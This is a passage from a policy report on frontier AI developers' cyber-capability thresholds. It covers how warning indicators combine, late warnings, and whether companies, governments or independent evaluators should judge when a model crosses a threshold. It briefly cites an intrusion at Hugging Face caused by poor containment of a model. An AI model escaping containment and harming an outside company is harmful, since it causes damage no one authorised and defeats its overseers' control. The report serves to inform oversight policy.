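Combining indicators can reduce false alarms or missed shifts, but it can't eliminate both. For example, two indicators might each catch 80% of real shifts and give a false alarm 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, an evaluator who waits for both will have false alarms only 1% of the time but catch only 64% of real shifts. An evaluator who acts on either one will catch 96% but have false alarms 19% of the time. Evaluators could reasonably let one indicator trigger a response that takes little effort, such as more testing, and require two for a response that takes much more.

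Real indicators aren't independent, however, and two that share a weakness provide less confirmation than they seem to. Malware samples and intrusion reports both overrepresent careless attackers, so both will probably miss the same careful group. Counts of published and exploited flaws can both rise because defenders are using AI.

The Hugging Face intrusion is the best example of a late warning. OpenAI first announced in August, after the intrusion, that a model might be Critical, and that model wasn't involved. A model evidently doesn't have to reach the highest threshold to cause a serious incident, particularly when the cause is poor containment and not a malicious user. OpenAI's definition of Critical wasn't necessarily wrong, since breaking into one company isn't the same as defeating many hardened systems.

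Thresholds based on observed harm are designed to trigger even later. They are useful mainly for correcting capability thresholds. A capability threshold is probably too high if attacks rise while every model is still below it. If models have been above it for a year and attacks haven't changed, the threshold may be too low, or the safeguards may be working.

### Should companies judge their own thresholds?

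Each of the three companies writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed them. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes several of Google's recent changes but criticises the reliance on internal judgement and the framework's thin section on governance, which says the company has clear responsibilities and escalation procedures but doesn't name anyone who holds those responsibilities.

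The case for self-assessment is mostly practical. Only the developer can test a model while it is still in training, and the developer can respond within hours. OpenAI's handling of Astra supports this, because the company announced an inconvenient conclusion a day after reaching it and delayed its own work. But the announcement also partly served OpenAI's interests, since warning that a forthcoming model may be too good at hacking also advertises the model.

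Self-assessment gets harder as models approach a threshold. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The same probably applies to hacking, since models now score near the maximum on many of the tests that used to give clear results. As assessments become more subjective, it matters more who makes them and what they stand to lose.

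Anthropic thinks outside bodies should eventually decide whether a developer's safety case is good enough, and its June 2026 policy proposal includes licensing for evaluators. Its current rules, however, guarantee an external review only if a risk report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the report leaves out important information. Hacking ability alone would not trigger a review, although the trust that oversees Anthropic can ask for one at any time.

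Letting a government decide also has problems, as the events of June showed. The Center for American Progress notes that the Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when the Commerce Department restricted the company's models. The two may be unrelated, but nobody can check without published criteria. Independent evaluators such as AISI are more open about their methods, but they depend on companies for access and can make mistakes, as AISI did when it misconfigured its hardest network.

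CSIS recommends recurring independent tests, with public money for secure practice networks and guaranteed access for evaluators. Developers could reasonably run the early tests and impose safeguards whenever they are worried, but need an outside body's agreement before lifting those safeguards or moving an alert threshold. That body would need published criteria and enough staff to answer quickly. Open-weight models are the only ones outsiders can fully test without the developer's permission, but those tests happen too late to stop the release.
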